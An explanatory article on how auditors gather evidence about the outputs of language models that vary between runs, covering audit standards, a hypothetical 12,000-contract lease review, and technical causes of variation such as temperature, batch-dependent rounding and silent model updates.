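# How auditors verify the outputs of AI systems that do not give the same answer twice

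## What auditors check, and what changes when outputs vary

An audit is an independent examination of accounts, controls, decisions or systems against a stated standard, and it ends in a conclusion that other people can rely on. Auditors have examined computer programs for decades, and much of their method relies on repetition. They run a calculation again on the same input, compare the two results and treat a difference as a sign of error. This works for deterministic programs, such as payroll software, which always give the same output for the same input. But it works badly for a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a request, because language models are non-deterministic, meaning they can give different outputs for what appears to be the same request.

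Some of the variation arises inside the model and the machines that run it. Some comes from inferred context, meaning information or assumptions that the system selected or filled in itself and that shape its output, such as passages it retrieved from a database, an earlier conversation, or one reading of an ambiguous instruction. Two clerks who type the same question can therefore get answers based on different information or assumptions. An auditor who repeats the question and gets a different answer cannot tell from that alone whether either answer is wrong.

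### Audit evidence and reasonable assurance

A company's auditor gives an opinion on whether its accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning an error or omission large enough to matter to the people who use the accounts. Auditors cannot check every transaction and estimate, and managers who collude can deceive even a careful auditor. Auditors therefore aim for reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty.

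The rules on controls also allow for occasional failure. A control is a step that an organisation builds into its work to prevent or catch errors, such as a second signature on a large payment. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, a control can count as effective even if it occasionally fails. The auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are deficiencies that leave a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get past the company's controls. When judging how serious a deficiency is, the auditor also considers what degree of assurance "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". An auditor can therefore rely on a system that is sometimes wrong, given good evidence about how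 often it is wrong and how much the errors could matter.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) restated the American definition of such evidence when it put a set of PCAOB amendments out for comment. In the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), audit evidence is all the information that the auditor uses in reaching the conclusions behind the opinion. It has to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is a measure of quantity. Appropriateness is a measure of quality, and it has two parts:

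- Relevance depends on the design and timing of the audit procedure. A signed delivery note bears on whether goods arrived and has little bearing on whether the customer will pay.
- Reliability depends on the nature and source of the information and on how the auditor came by it, including whether the audited company supplied it and whether that company's controls over it work.

Collecting more evidence does not make up for its poor quality, so even ten thousand outputs from a system that nobody has checked are weak evidence.

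Auditors collect much of their evidence through tests of controls, which examine whether a control works, and substantive procedures, which look for misstatements in the figures. The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff about the control, watching staff operate it, inspecting documents, and reperformance, in which the auditor repeats a procedure or control and compares the result with the original. Asking staff is never enough alone. Auditors should gather more evidence when the risk attached to a control is higher, and they generally need less evidence to conclude that a control has failed than to conclude that it works. A few good outputs from a non-deterministic system are therefore weak evidence that it works, even though a few bad ones may be enough to reject it.

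### The proposed revision of ISA 500

Many countries outside the United States adopt the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. ISA 500 covers audit evidence. In August 2026 the board published a proposed replacement, *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence* (2026), which is open for comment until 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the fourth quarter of 2027, and the board proposes at least 18 months between approval and the effective date. Auditors will work under the existing standard until the new one takes effect, which is unlikely before 2029.

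Under proposed international standards, information would become audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it, according to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board for its own consultation. If a client emails the auditor a spreadsheet of an AI model's answers, the spreadsheet would not be audit evidence until the auditor had tested it.

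The draft would also give auditors more work. They would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, whereas the existing standard requires them only to consider these matters. They would have to obtain evidence about reliability, either by testing the controls over the information or by other procedures. The draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias, and credibility. The auditor would judge which of these are significant for the purpose at hand, although the draft gives particular weight to accuracy and completeness when the audited organisation produced the information itself.

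Repeatability is not one of the five attributes. An answer can be accurate, complete and authentic even if the system would give a different one tomorrow. Once an auditor has established those attributes for the answer that was used, the auditor does not have to make the system produce it again under this list. The difficulty is establishing them for thousands of answers at once.

The IAASB deliberately wrote no rules for particular technologies. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) defends general principles as the best way to keep standards relevant while technology changes quickly. An appendix would give guidance on using "technological tools", the draft's new term for automated tools and techniques. The drawback of general principles is that two firms could read the same one and do quite different amounts of work on the same model. Staff of New Zealand's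 auditing standards board, the NZAuASB (2026), expect the proposals to make audit work more consistent, but they also expect extra effort to prove that information is reliable, with proportionately higher costs for small practices.

A companion draft, the revision of ISA 330 on responses to risk, deals more directly with varying outputs. It includes explanatory material on how emerging technologies might affect the consistency of automated controls, and the board is asking respondents whether they support that material, according to the AUASB's list of consultation questions. The draft would let auditors respond to some risks with tests of controls alone, provided that the inherent risk (the risk before any controls) is not at the higher end, the risk is not a significant one, and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. It would also drop the existing rule that auditors perform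 substantive procedures on every material class of transactions, balance and disclosure whatever the assessed risk. In the United States, by contrast, the PCAOB expects substantive procedures for every relevant assertion in the accounts, however well the controls performed. If the international change survives consultation, an auditor could in some cases base a conclusion entirely on an automated control, so the consistency of that control would matter a good deal.

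### How auditors test a deterministic program

Suppose a lender's software calculates the interest on each loan from the balance, a table of rates and the number of days. The auditor wants to rely on it for a year's interest income, which may be the sum of two million calculations. The work usually goes like this:

1. The auditor tests the general controls around the software: who has access to it, who can change it and with whose approval, and how the company runs it from day to day.
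2. The auditor picks one loan of each type that the software treats differently. Many auditors test an automated control just once for each type.
3. The auditor reperforms the calculation. On a balance of 100,000 at 6% for 30 days, the interest is 100,000 × 0.06 × 30/365, or 493.15. If the software also produced 493.15, the control worked for that loan.
4. The auditor extends the result to every other loan of the type, and in later years carries it forward for as long as the program stays unchanged.

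The PCAOB calls carrying a test result forward to later audits "benchmarking". The first successful test of an automated control sets a baseline. In the next audit, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating that test. To do so, the auditor must continue to test the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations, find them effective, and verify that the automated control has not changed since the baseline. Benchmarking is allowed because fully automated controls generally do not break down through human failure.

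Benchmarking has limits even for ordinary software. The interest calculation depends on the rate table, so an intact program gives the wrong interest if the table is corrupted. Benchmarking suits controls that the auditor can match to a defined program, in applications that change little and have reliable records of when the company last compiled the programs in use. It also suits purchased software whose vendor does not let customers modify the code. The auditor has to set a new baseline from time to time because circumstances can change even if the program does not. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that was designed on the assumption that a file holds only positive amounts and stops working once someone posts a credit.

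When auditors extend one result to all the others, they assume that the same input gives the same output. An auditor who recalculates the interest on one loan can draw a conclusion about the other loans only if an unchanged program keeps behaving the same way. Relying on that result the next year extends the assumption to that year too. Auditors don't need the assumption to test access and change controls, which shows that nobody altered the program, or to check the one loan, because they work out the correct figure independently.

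The inference fails for a language model for two reasons. First, an unchanged model can give different outputs for the same input. Second, even a model that always repeated itself would not apply one short rule to every item, as the interest program does, so its handling of one document is poor evidence of how it will handle the next, where the wording is different. Switching off the randomness, if that could be done completely, would fix only the first problem.

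The rest of the benchmarking argument weakens too. An auditor can check that a rate table has not changed. Inferred context plays a similar role for a language model, but the system may assemble it anew for every request. The auditor also cannot point to the lines of code that contain the rule. The PCAOB lists automation among the factors that affect a control's risk, and automation generally lowers that risk if the general controls work. It also lists the control's complexity and the significance of the judgments involved. A language model that makes a judgment is both automated and complex, so an auditor who rated it as lower risk because it is automated would leave out the other two factors.

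Auditors already test controls that vary when they test decisions made by people. A credit manager who approves loans may decide a borderline case differently on a Monday and a Friday, so auditors examine a number of approvals spread over time, rather than just one, and work out what any failures imply. A language model calls for a similar approach, with sample sizes that depend on how much error the auditor can accept.

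### A case: 12,000 supplier contracts

A hypothetical company has 12,000 supplier contracts and needs to know which of them contain a lease. Under international and American accounting rules, a company that leases an asset generally has to record on its balance sheet both its right to use the asset and the payments it owes. Leases are often part of contracts that are called something else. For example, a haulage agreement that gives the customer control of six identified trucks for three years may contain a lease, but it may not if the haulier has a real right to swap the trucks for others whenever that suits it.

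The company uses a language model to check whether each contract contains a lease. The model answers yes for 1,200 contracts and no for 10,800, with a short explanation each time. Nobody knows yet how many of these answers are right.

If the model wrongly marks a contract as containing a lease, staff will try to account for a lease that does not exist, and they may notice the mistake when they work out the payments. If it misses a lease, a liability stays off the balance sheet, and probably nobody opens the contract again. Any missed leases are among the 10,800 contracts the model marked "no", nine times as many as it marked "yes".

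Ordinary documents and instructions can leave the system to infer context. The haulage agreement may refer to a master agreement in another folder, which the system retrieves in one run and misses in the next. The word "lease" has both an everyday legal sense and an accounting one, and the model may apply either unless the instruction specifies which.

The five attributes in the proposed ISA 500 can each be applied to these answers. Accuracy means that the answer is right about whether the contract contains a lease. Completeness means that all 12,000 contracts reached the model with their amendments, and that every one got an answer. Authenticity means that the answer on file is the one the model gave, unedited. Absence of bias means that errors don't lean one way, for instance towards "no" in contracts that use the language of services. Credibility depends on which model gave the answers,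 who set it up, and what reason there is to trust that setup for this task.

### Reproducibility and traceability

People who ask whether an AI system is reproducible may mean any of three things. Here, a run is one execution of the system on one request, including everything the system read and did before producing its output.

- **Exact reproduction:** a repeated run gives the identical output. The haulage contract gets a yes with the same explanation, word for word.
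- **Same-answer reproduction:** a repeated run gives the same conclusion, though the wording may differ. The contract gets a yes again, with a differently phrased explanation.
- **Statistical reproduction:** repeated runs over many items give the same error rate within a stated margin, though single answers may differ.

Exact reproduction of every item guarantees the other two, but neither of them guarantees exact reproduction. If a model is wrong about five of 100 test documents in the first run and about five different ones in the second, the error rate is 5% both times, so the system reproduces statistically, yet ten of the 100 answers have changed. Statistical reproduction may be enough for an auditor who wants to know roughly how many answers in a large population are wrong, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether one particular contract contains a lease.

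The level of reproducibility to ask for therefore depends on the use. Requiring exact reproduction would mean rejecting a system for changing "because" to "since", while requiring only statistical reproduction could mean accepting one that changes which contracts it classifies as leases, which matters if one of them is a large lease, such as for an office tower. No level of reproducibility ensures that the answers are correct, since a program that answers "no" for every contract would reproduce exactly but miss every lease.

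Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the inputs, sources, versions and people that produced it. A system can have traceability without reproducibility, and vice versa. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), a review of what makes AI systems open to audit, cites earlier work that lists the two separately among the things that help.

An output can be reproducible without being traceable. For example, an old spreadsheet might turn supplier data into a risk score. The same data always produces the same score, but nobody recorded who wrote the formula, where last year's data came from, or which version produced the score in the file. An auditor can confirm the arithmetic without learning why the company used that formula.

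Suppose the company stored everything about the model's run on the haulage contract: the contract text, the master agreement that the system retrieved, the instruction, the model version, the settings, the answer, and the name of the employee who accepted it. An auditor repeats the request and gets a no, where the original answer was yes. The original answer is still fully traceable. The auditor can see what the model was given and who relied on the result, read the same documents, and decide whether yes was correct. The stored record is strong evidence of what happened but much weaker evidence that the answer was right, which is easy to forget when the record is long and neatly organised.

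For non-deterministic systems, traceability is often the more useful of the two. Auditors can also still reperform the work by reading the contract and reaching an independent answer. Asking the model again instead gives evidence about its stability, but a second yes may only repeat the same mistake.

### Three audit situations

The same model, working on the same contracts, can come before an auditor in three ways.

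**The auditor uses the tool.** An audit firm runs the model over its client's contracts to look for leases that the client missed. The firm chose the system, can repeat runs and can keep whatever records it likes. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Auditors already use software to analyse entire populations of transactions. The amendments that the SEC published cover that kind of analysis for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, but do not deal specifically with artificial intelligence. Among other things, they require an auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes to achieve the objective of each. The IAASB plans a series of guides on firms' own tools. A guide to quality management before deployment is due in early 2027, one on use and oversight within an engagement in April or May, and an edition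 that adds monitoring after deployment in July or August.

**The audited organisation uses the tool.** The company runs the model to prepare its lease accounting, and the auditor gives an opinion on the accounts. The model's answers count as information produced by the company, so the auditor must be satisfied that they are accurate and complete, and depends on whatever records the company kept. The auditor can also bypass the model by reading contracts and testing the lease figures directly. A clean result from these tests is evidence about the figures, but it does not prove that the model is an effective control. The PCAOB does not allow auditors to infer that a control is effective from an absence of misstatements; they must test the control directly. The result could also be clean because an employee caught the model's errors later, or because the year had few unusual contracts.

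**The AI system is itself the subject of the audit.** A regulator, a customer or the developer hires someone to examine the lease-finding system and report on it. The auditor can no longer work around the system, because its behaviour is what is being audited. The standard to audit against may also be unsettled. Accounts have an established reporting framework, whereas Verma and colleagues describe a field that still lacks standardised tools and metrics, and where developers often treat documentation as optional. They define auditability as the capacity of a system to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. They distinguish this from explainability, because an auditor may be able to evaluate a system from its logs, data and test results even if nobody can explain how the model reached a given answer.

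Who performs this third kind of audit affects what they can examine and how much outsiders trust their findings. Internal audit teams can examine source code and training data before release, but according to research that Verma and colleagues review, outsiders do not regard their work as credible and independent, partly because organisations rarely publish the results. External auditors are independent but may lack this access. Under the European Union's AI Act, independent organisations designated by member states, called notified bodies, check the technical documentation and development procedures of certain high-risk systems. Journalists can also perform audits. ProPublica, an American news organisation, examined COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and reported racial bias against Black defendants.

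If the company and its audit firm use the same model on the same 12,000 contracts, their answers may agree because the model makes the same mistakes for both. The auditor should therefore give that agreement little weight.

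## Finding out why the same request gives different outputs

Suppose the model marks the haulage agreement as a lease on Monday and as not a lease on Tuesday, although the clerk typed the same request both times. The model may have picked its words at random, or the system may have found the master agreement on Monday and missed it on Tuesday. Changing the settings can reduce random variation, but it will not fix a search that misses documents. The auditor therefore needs to know the cause before deciding what to ask for and whom to ask.

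### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far, including the part of the answer it has already written, to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the pick. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula, in which yᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature:

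P(i) = exp(yᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

Say the next token will be the verdict on the haulage agreement, and only three tokens are in play: "yes" with a score of 2, "no" with 1 and "unclear" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "yes" has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. Other temperatures spread the same scores differently:

| Temperature | "yes" | "no" | "unclear" |
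|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, about one run in three gives a verdict other than "yes". At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. Temperature never changes which token scores highest, so if the top-scoring verdict is wrong, lowering the temperature makes the model give that wrong verdict more often.

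An early pick affects everything after it, because the model calculates each new score from the text so far. An explanation that opens with the haulier's right to swap trucks may reach a different verdict from one that opens with the six identified trucks. A system that writes out its reasoning makes hundreds of picks before it reaches the verdict.

Some suppliers let users fix the seed, the number from which software generates its random picks. A fixed seed helps when the temperature is above zero, but according to the newsletter zansara, it affects only how tokens are picked, not other sources of variation. Some suppliers may not offer a temperature setting. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) compared eight leading models using each supplier's default sampling, because the suppliers did not all offer an equivalent temperature control.

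### Rounding and server load

A temperature of zero removes the deliberate randomness, yet hosted models still give different outputs for identical inputs. The explanation starts with how computers add. At ordinary (double) precision, a computer keeps about 16 significant digits of a number and rounds off the rest, so the order of an addition can change its result:

- (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
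- 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ = 0

Both lines add the same three numbers. In the second, the sum inside the brackets needs 20 digits, so the computer rounds it back to −10²⁰ and the 1 disappears. The effect also occurs with less extreme numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all tiny. A language model performs a huge number of such additions for every token, usually at lower precision.

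Horace He repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics chip and got an identical result every time. He found that the order of additions mostly does not vary for the reason many engineers had assumed, which is that the chip runs thousands of calculations at once and adds whichever results arrive first.

The order of addition changes with the number of other people using the server. A server groups requests from different users into a batch and processes them together. When the batch is large, each processor can work through whole sums by itself, but when it is small, the software may split each sum between several processors so that none is idle, which changes the order in which the numbers are added. An identical batch would give identical outputs, but a user cannot see or control the other requests, so the variation looks random to them. Atil and colleagues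 had seen a hint of this a year earlier, when they ran a small model on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations and got the same results each time.

Usually the rounding doesn't change the text, because one token is much more probable than the others. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several chips, models and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Short answers also varied less, since they contain fewer tokens that could change. In the contract case, this suggests that the obvious leases and non-leases will mostly keep their verdicts, and that the verdicts that change will be on borderline contracts, where an auditor would want the most certainty.

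### Batch-invariant kernels

The remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip. He rewrote the kernels for the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones. The new attention kernel, for example, always cuts a long sum into pieces of the same size, such as 256 items, instead of varying the size with how busy the chip is.

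He tested the fix by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero. With standard kernels, the model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

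The fix makes the model slower. On a server with one graphics chip and a smaller model, 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel, about 60% longer than the standard software. He had put little effort into making it faster, so further work could probably reduce the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same approach into SGLang, a program for running models on servers. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) names two other methods, LLM-42 and CoRun, that are also meant to reduce the variation at this level.

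A company that runs its own model can therefore reproduce outputs exactly if it accepts slower answers, while one that buys access to a hosted model has to ask its supplier for exact reproduction. Often neither needs it. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* argues that a controlled process does not require every model execution to be deterministic, and that what matters is whether the variation reaches the official record. If only the yes or no from each contract enters the lease register, a change from "Queens" to "New York City" does not reach the register.

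*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes a way to measure, from outside, the randomness that remains in a hosted model at temperature zero. The tester sends the model the same requests many times at that setting and measures how often its answers match. The tester then runs a tightly controlled local model at a range of temperatures to find the one at which its answers vary by the same amount, which is called the hosted model's "background temperature". The pilot tested OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano on 200 questions, using a small local model that gave 32 identical answers to each question at temperature zero. The method needs no access to the supplier's servers, which would suit an auditor comparing suppliers. But the result depends on the questions and local model the tester chooses, and a single average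 can hide a few questions whose answers change often.

### Expert routing, hardware changes and silent updates

Many large models contain sub-networks called experts. To save computing power, a routing component picks only a few of them to process each token. When two experts score almost equally, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the token then goes through quite different calculations. In some designs each expert also accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch, so other users' requests can push a token to a different expert. *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists expert routing among the causes of randomness that remain at temperature zero. The Qwen3 model in He's test also has experts, but it gave identical outputs once the kernels were fixed, so routing does not have to add randomness of its own.

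Different hardware can also change the order of addition. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that responses differed significantly when the number or version of graphics chips changed. Models that reason at length were especially sensitive, because a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and sometimes a different answer. Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition only for one combination of chip and software, so a new chip may still give a different result.

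Suppliers also change the models themselves, sometimes without telling anyone. *PromptResponse* (2026), a paper on prompts for coding, cites work by Chen and colleagues as evidence that the accuracy of the same GPT-4 model changed over time on tasks such as identifying prime numbers. Recording the model version helps, but *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that older models can still be hard to get back.

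An update can do more damage than rounding because it may amount to a change of model. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) examined three cases where texts labelled by models were used in regressions, which estimate how one quantity moves with another. In one case, the choice of model reversed the direction of an estimated effect. In another, the choice made little difference among good models. The effects of model choice were hard to predict. A statistical correction based on hand-labelled texts removed the bias in all three cases, although the estimates became less precise when there were few hand labels.

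Unannounced model updates leave a different pattern from random variation. Answers from before the update agree with each other, as do answers from after it, but the two groups differ. An auditor who has only one answer from each period cannot tell whether an update or chance caused the difference, and may need other evidence of which model the supplier was serving.

### Inputs that differed without anyone noticing

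All these causes can change an output even when the model receives exactly the same full input, which consists of the user's request and any standing instructions, retrieved passages, earlier conversation and results from tools. The user typically sees only the request. If another part of the full input changed, even a deterministic model could give a different answer.

Inferred context can change between two runs in several ways:

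- A search returns different passages, because someone added documents to the database or because the search itself varies. The master agreement may rank fifth on Monday and sixth on Tuesday, when the system passes on only the top five.
- The system carries over an earlier conversation. A clerk who spent the morning on service contracts may get an answer that leans towards services, while a colleague who starts afresh does not.
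- A tool returns a new result, such as today's exchange rate or a supplier record that someone updated overnight.
- The model reads an ambiguous word, such as "lease", differently in the two runs.

Comparing inputs won't reveal an ambiguous instruction, because the instruction is the same in both runs. How the model interpreted it may be visible only in the model's explanation, if at all. The auditor can test for ambiguity by rewriting the instruction so that it has only one meaning and checking whether the answers vary less.

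Passages can also go missing after the search has found them. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) examined the step in their own organisation's system that fits retrieved text into the limited space available to the model. In 118 of 221 selected cases (53%), this step cut the text containing the answer before the model received it. After a repair, the step kept the text in all 221 cases. Ozturk and Aydiner selected the cases, so the 53% is not an estimate of how often this happens elsewhere. But the cases show that a log of retrieved documents could list the master agreement even though the relevant clause never reached the model, so the auditor needs the full input as the model received it.

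Outputs also vary because people phrase the same request differently. In *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of wording from the effect of chance. They had a model reword each question five times without changing its meaning, and ran each version five times on six models. For graduate-level science questions, repeated runs caused more of the variation in scores than rewording did (the variance from repetition alone was 0.099). For questions that required reading a passage and counting or calculating from it, rewording caused slightly more (0.043 against 0.035). Contract review is more like the reading task, so letting every clerk phrase the lease question freely probably adds about as much variation as chance does. Giving all clerks the same fixed instruction removes this added variation.

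If the company stored the full input of each run, the auditor can separate these causes in a few steps:

1. Compare the two full inputs. If they differ, run the system on both of them several times and see whether the answers follow the inputs.
2. If they are identical, send the saved input several times within a short period. If the answers vary, sampling or rounding is probably at work, and a temperature of zero, where available, will show how much of it is sampling.
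3. If the recent answers agree with each other but not with the original, suspect a change of model, hardware or software since then.

Without the full inputs, the auditor can observe that the answers changed but can only guess why.

### How much outputs vary in practice

Atil and colleagues were among the first to measure the variation systematically. They ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs of the same model. Their results on 282 professional accounting questions, with five worked examples in each request, show how stability and accuracy can part ways:

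| Model | Same answer in all ten runs | Identical text in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.7% of questions | 4.6% | 74.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.1% of questions | 76.6% | 50.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave much more consistent answers but got about half the questions wrong, so an auditor who chose between the two models on consistency alone would have picked the less accurate one. Both models are long out of date, and the figures are now useful mainly as evidence that the same request could give different outputs even under the strictest settings users could choose.

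Later tests at temperature zero have sometimes found much less variation in totals. *MemCode* (2026) repeated a 1,540-question test six times with GPT-4o mini, and the best and worst runs differed by 13 correct answers, or 0.84 percentage points. But this is only statistical reproduction, so the totals don't show how many individual answers changed.

In finance and accounting research, Coqueret and colleagues had models classify the sentiment of corporate filings, then examined how such variation affected regressions that used the classifications as data. They conclude that researchers should treat outputs as draws from a distribution rather than fixed measurements, and that outputs generally cannot be reproduced exactly through a supplier's interface. Running a model with published weights locally gives more control, but the output still depends on all the hardware and software used to run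 it.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the variation does. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, repeated a range of finance and accounting tasks 50 times and found that statistical inferences based on the outputs stayed "remarkably robust". Combining the answers from three to five runs also made them much more consistent. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made a forecast three times for each of 6,075 survey responses, and only about 4% of the variance was between repeats, while about 96% was between responses. But when Yu (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Volatility*, used a model to rate news sentences and picked American shares from the ratings, the portfolios and their returns varied even more than the ratings did.

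These findings may be compatible. A regression over thousands of items averages out many small random errors, while a portfolio depends on which shares score highest, and a slight change in score can move a share in or out. Lease accounting resembles both cases. Random errors on thousands of small contracts may largely cancel out in the total, but a flipped verdict on a large lease, such as one for an office tower, will still distort it.

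The type of question also greatly affects how much the answers vary. Bagal and colleagues gave leading models of 2026 a set of 100 customer comments and asked each open question ten times, such as what the top five reasons for the feedback were. They measured "theme churn", which is 1 − 2M/(K₁ + K₂), where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in two answers and M is the number that match. Two lists of five with two themes in common score 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. Among the models that returned enough valid answers, Claude Fable 5 was the steadiest, with an average of 0.616. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.706 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 0.877.

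Some of this churn comes from the measurement, since software had to decide when two differently worded themes were the same. The exact figure means little by itself because it depends on how strictly the software matches themes. In a second round with Claude Fable 5, churn on 100 comments was 0.552 at the chosen threshold, 0.357 at a looser one and 0.812 at a stricter one.

Fixed categories made a much larger difference than the choice of model. In a test that used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout on 1,000 comments, churn fell from 0.765 to 0.104 when the system reused a stored list of themes and earlier decisions about which comments belonged to each. The counts for matching themes agreed exactly. Splitting the comments into ten batches without fixed categories did not help, and churn was 0.841. But the comments had been classified before the test began, and rebuilding the list could bring back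 some of the variation. Bagal and colleagues measured stability, not accuracy. For the contracts, a yes-or-no question with a written definition of a lease should vary less than a request to "list any accounting issues".

Agents add more places where results can vary. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and calls tools, such as a search or a calendar. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks at a temperature of 1, and made sure that the tools always returned the same result for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details that the agent passed to them, such as search terms and dates. Fewer than 5% of the final texts matched exactly. The details were less similar for ambiguous requests (0.52) than for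 clear ones (0.72).

Runs were also correct less often when the sequence of tools varied, with 90.2% correct where the sequence was stable and 61.2% where it was less stable. Variation in the details, such as searching for "Alice" or "alice", did not predict errors, since both searches often find the same person. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents may vary less. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) reran agents based on Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4 Flash three times in four set-ups, and the standard deviation of the overall scores ranged from 0.19 to 2.83 percentage points.

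### Causes of variation and who can control them

The last column of the table gives the level of reproducibility an auditor can reasonably expect while the cause is present, or once it is under control. When several causes operate at once, the weakest level applies.

| Cause | How to detect it | Who can control it | Reproducibility that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token picks (temperature above zero) | Repeat the saved full input, then repeat it at temperature zero if possible | The user, if the supplier offers the setting | Statistical; same-answer for clear-cut items |
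| Rounding and server load | Repeat the saved full input at temperature zero, at busy and quiet times | Whoever runs the server | Exact with batch-invariant kernels; otherwise same-answer for clear-cut items |
| Expert routing | Hard to separate from rounding from outside; the operator can log which experts the model used | Whoever runs the server | As for rounding |
| New hardware or server software | Compare configurations from before and after the change | Whoever runs the server | Exact only until the change; test again for the other levels |
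| Silent model update | Rerun fixed test items and look for a shift after one date | The supplier; the customer can choose a fixed version where one exists, or run a model locally | None can be assumed until someone tests the new model |
| Different retrieved passages, conversation history or tool results | Compare the full inputs as the model received them | Whoever built or configured the system | With the inputs frozen, whatever level the model itself allows |
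| Different wording by different users | Compare the requests; try several wordings of one request | The organisation, by fixing the instruction | With one fixed wording, whatever level the model itself allows |
| Ambiguous instruction | Rewrite it for each possible meaning and compare the answers | Whoever writes the instruction | Often only statistical until someone removes the ambiguity |

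## Deciding how far the system can be relied on

Fixing the instructions and settings removes some of the variation in a system's outputs, but usually not all of it. The auditor then has to decide whether a system that still varies is acceptable for the purpose. If it is, the auditor sets a tolerable error rate, the highest rate of wrong outputs at which the auditor would still rely on the system for that purpose.

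Both decisions depend on how the company uses the model's answers. Suppose the company's lawyers will read all 12,000 supplier contracts anyway, and the model only suggests which ones to read first. A missed lease then does little harm, because someone will find it a few weeks later. If the model's answers go straight into the lease register, the same mistake leaves a liability off the balance sheet.

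Regulators differ on when to allow systems that can give different answers to the same question. The UK's audit regulator accepts them if other safeguards make up for their weaknesses, while draft European rules for medicine factories would bar them from critical work.

### The UK guidance of March 2026

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the United Kingdom. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is for the technical teams that build AI tools inside audit firms. It divides the risks to the quality of an audit into three groups:

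- Deficient output, where the tool's output is itself flawed.
- Misuse of output, where the output is sound but the auditor misreads it or uses it wrongly. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool looks for leases in contracts and summarises the relevant sections. The auditor takes this for a summary of the whole contracts, and so never looks for other obligations that belong in the accounts.
- Non-compliant methodology, where the firm's own audit method breaches auditing standards, even though the output is sound and staff follow the method.

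The last risk is greater with AI because its results are hard to compare with those of older procedures. A model can read all 12,000 contracts, but each of its answers may be less conclusive than a careful human reading. A firm that treated these answers as equal to 12,000 careful human readings would overstate its evidence. The FRC allows an AI procedure to produce less persuasive evidence than the procedure it replaces, if the firm is realistic about the difference and the audit as a whole meets the standards.

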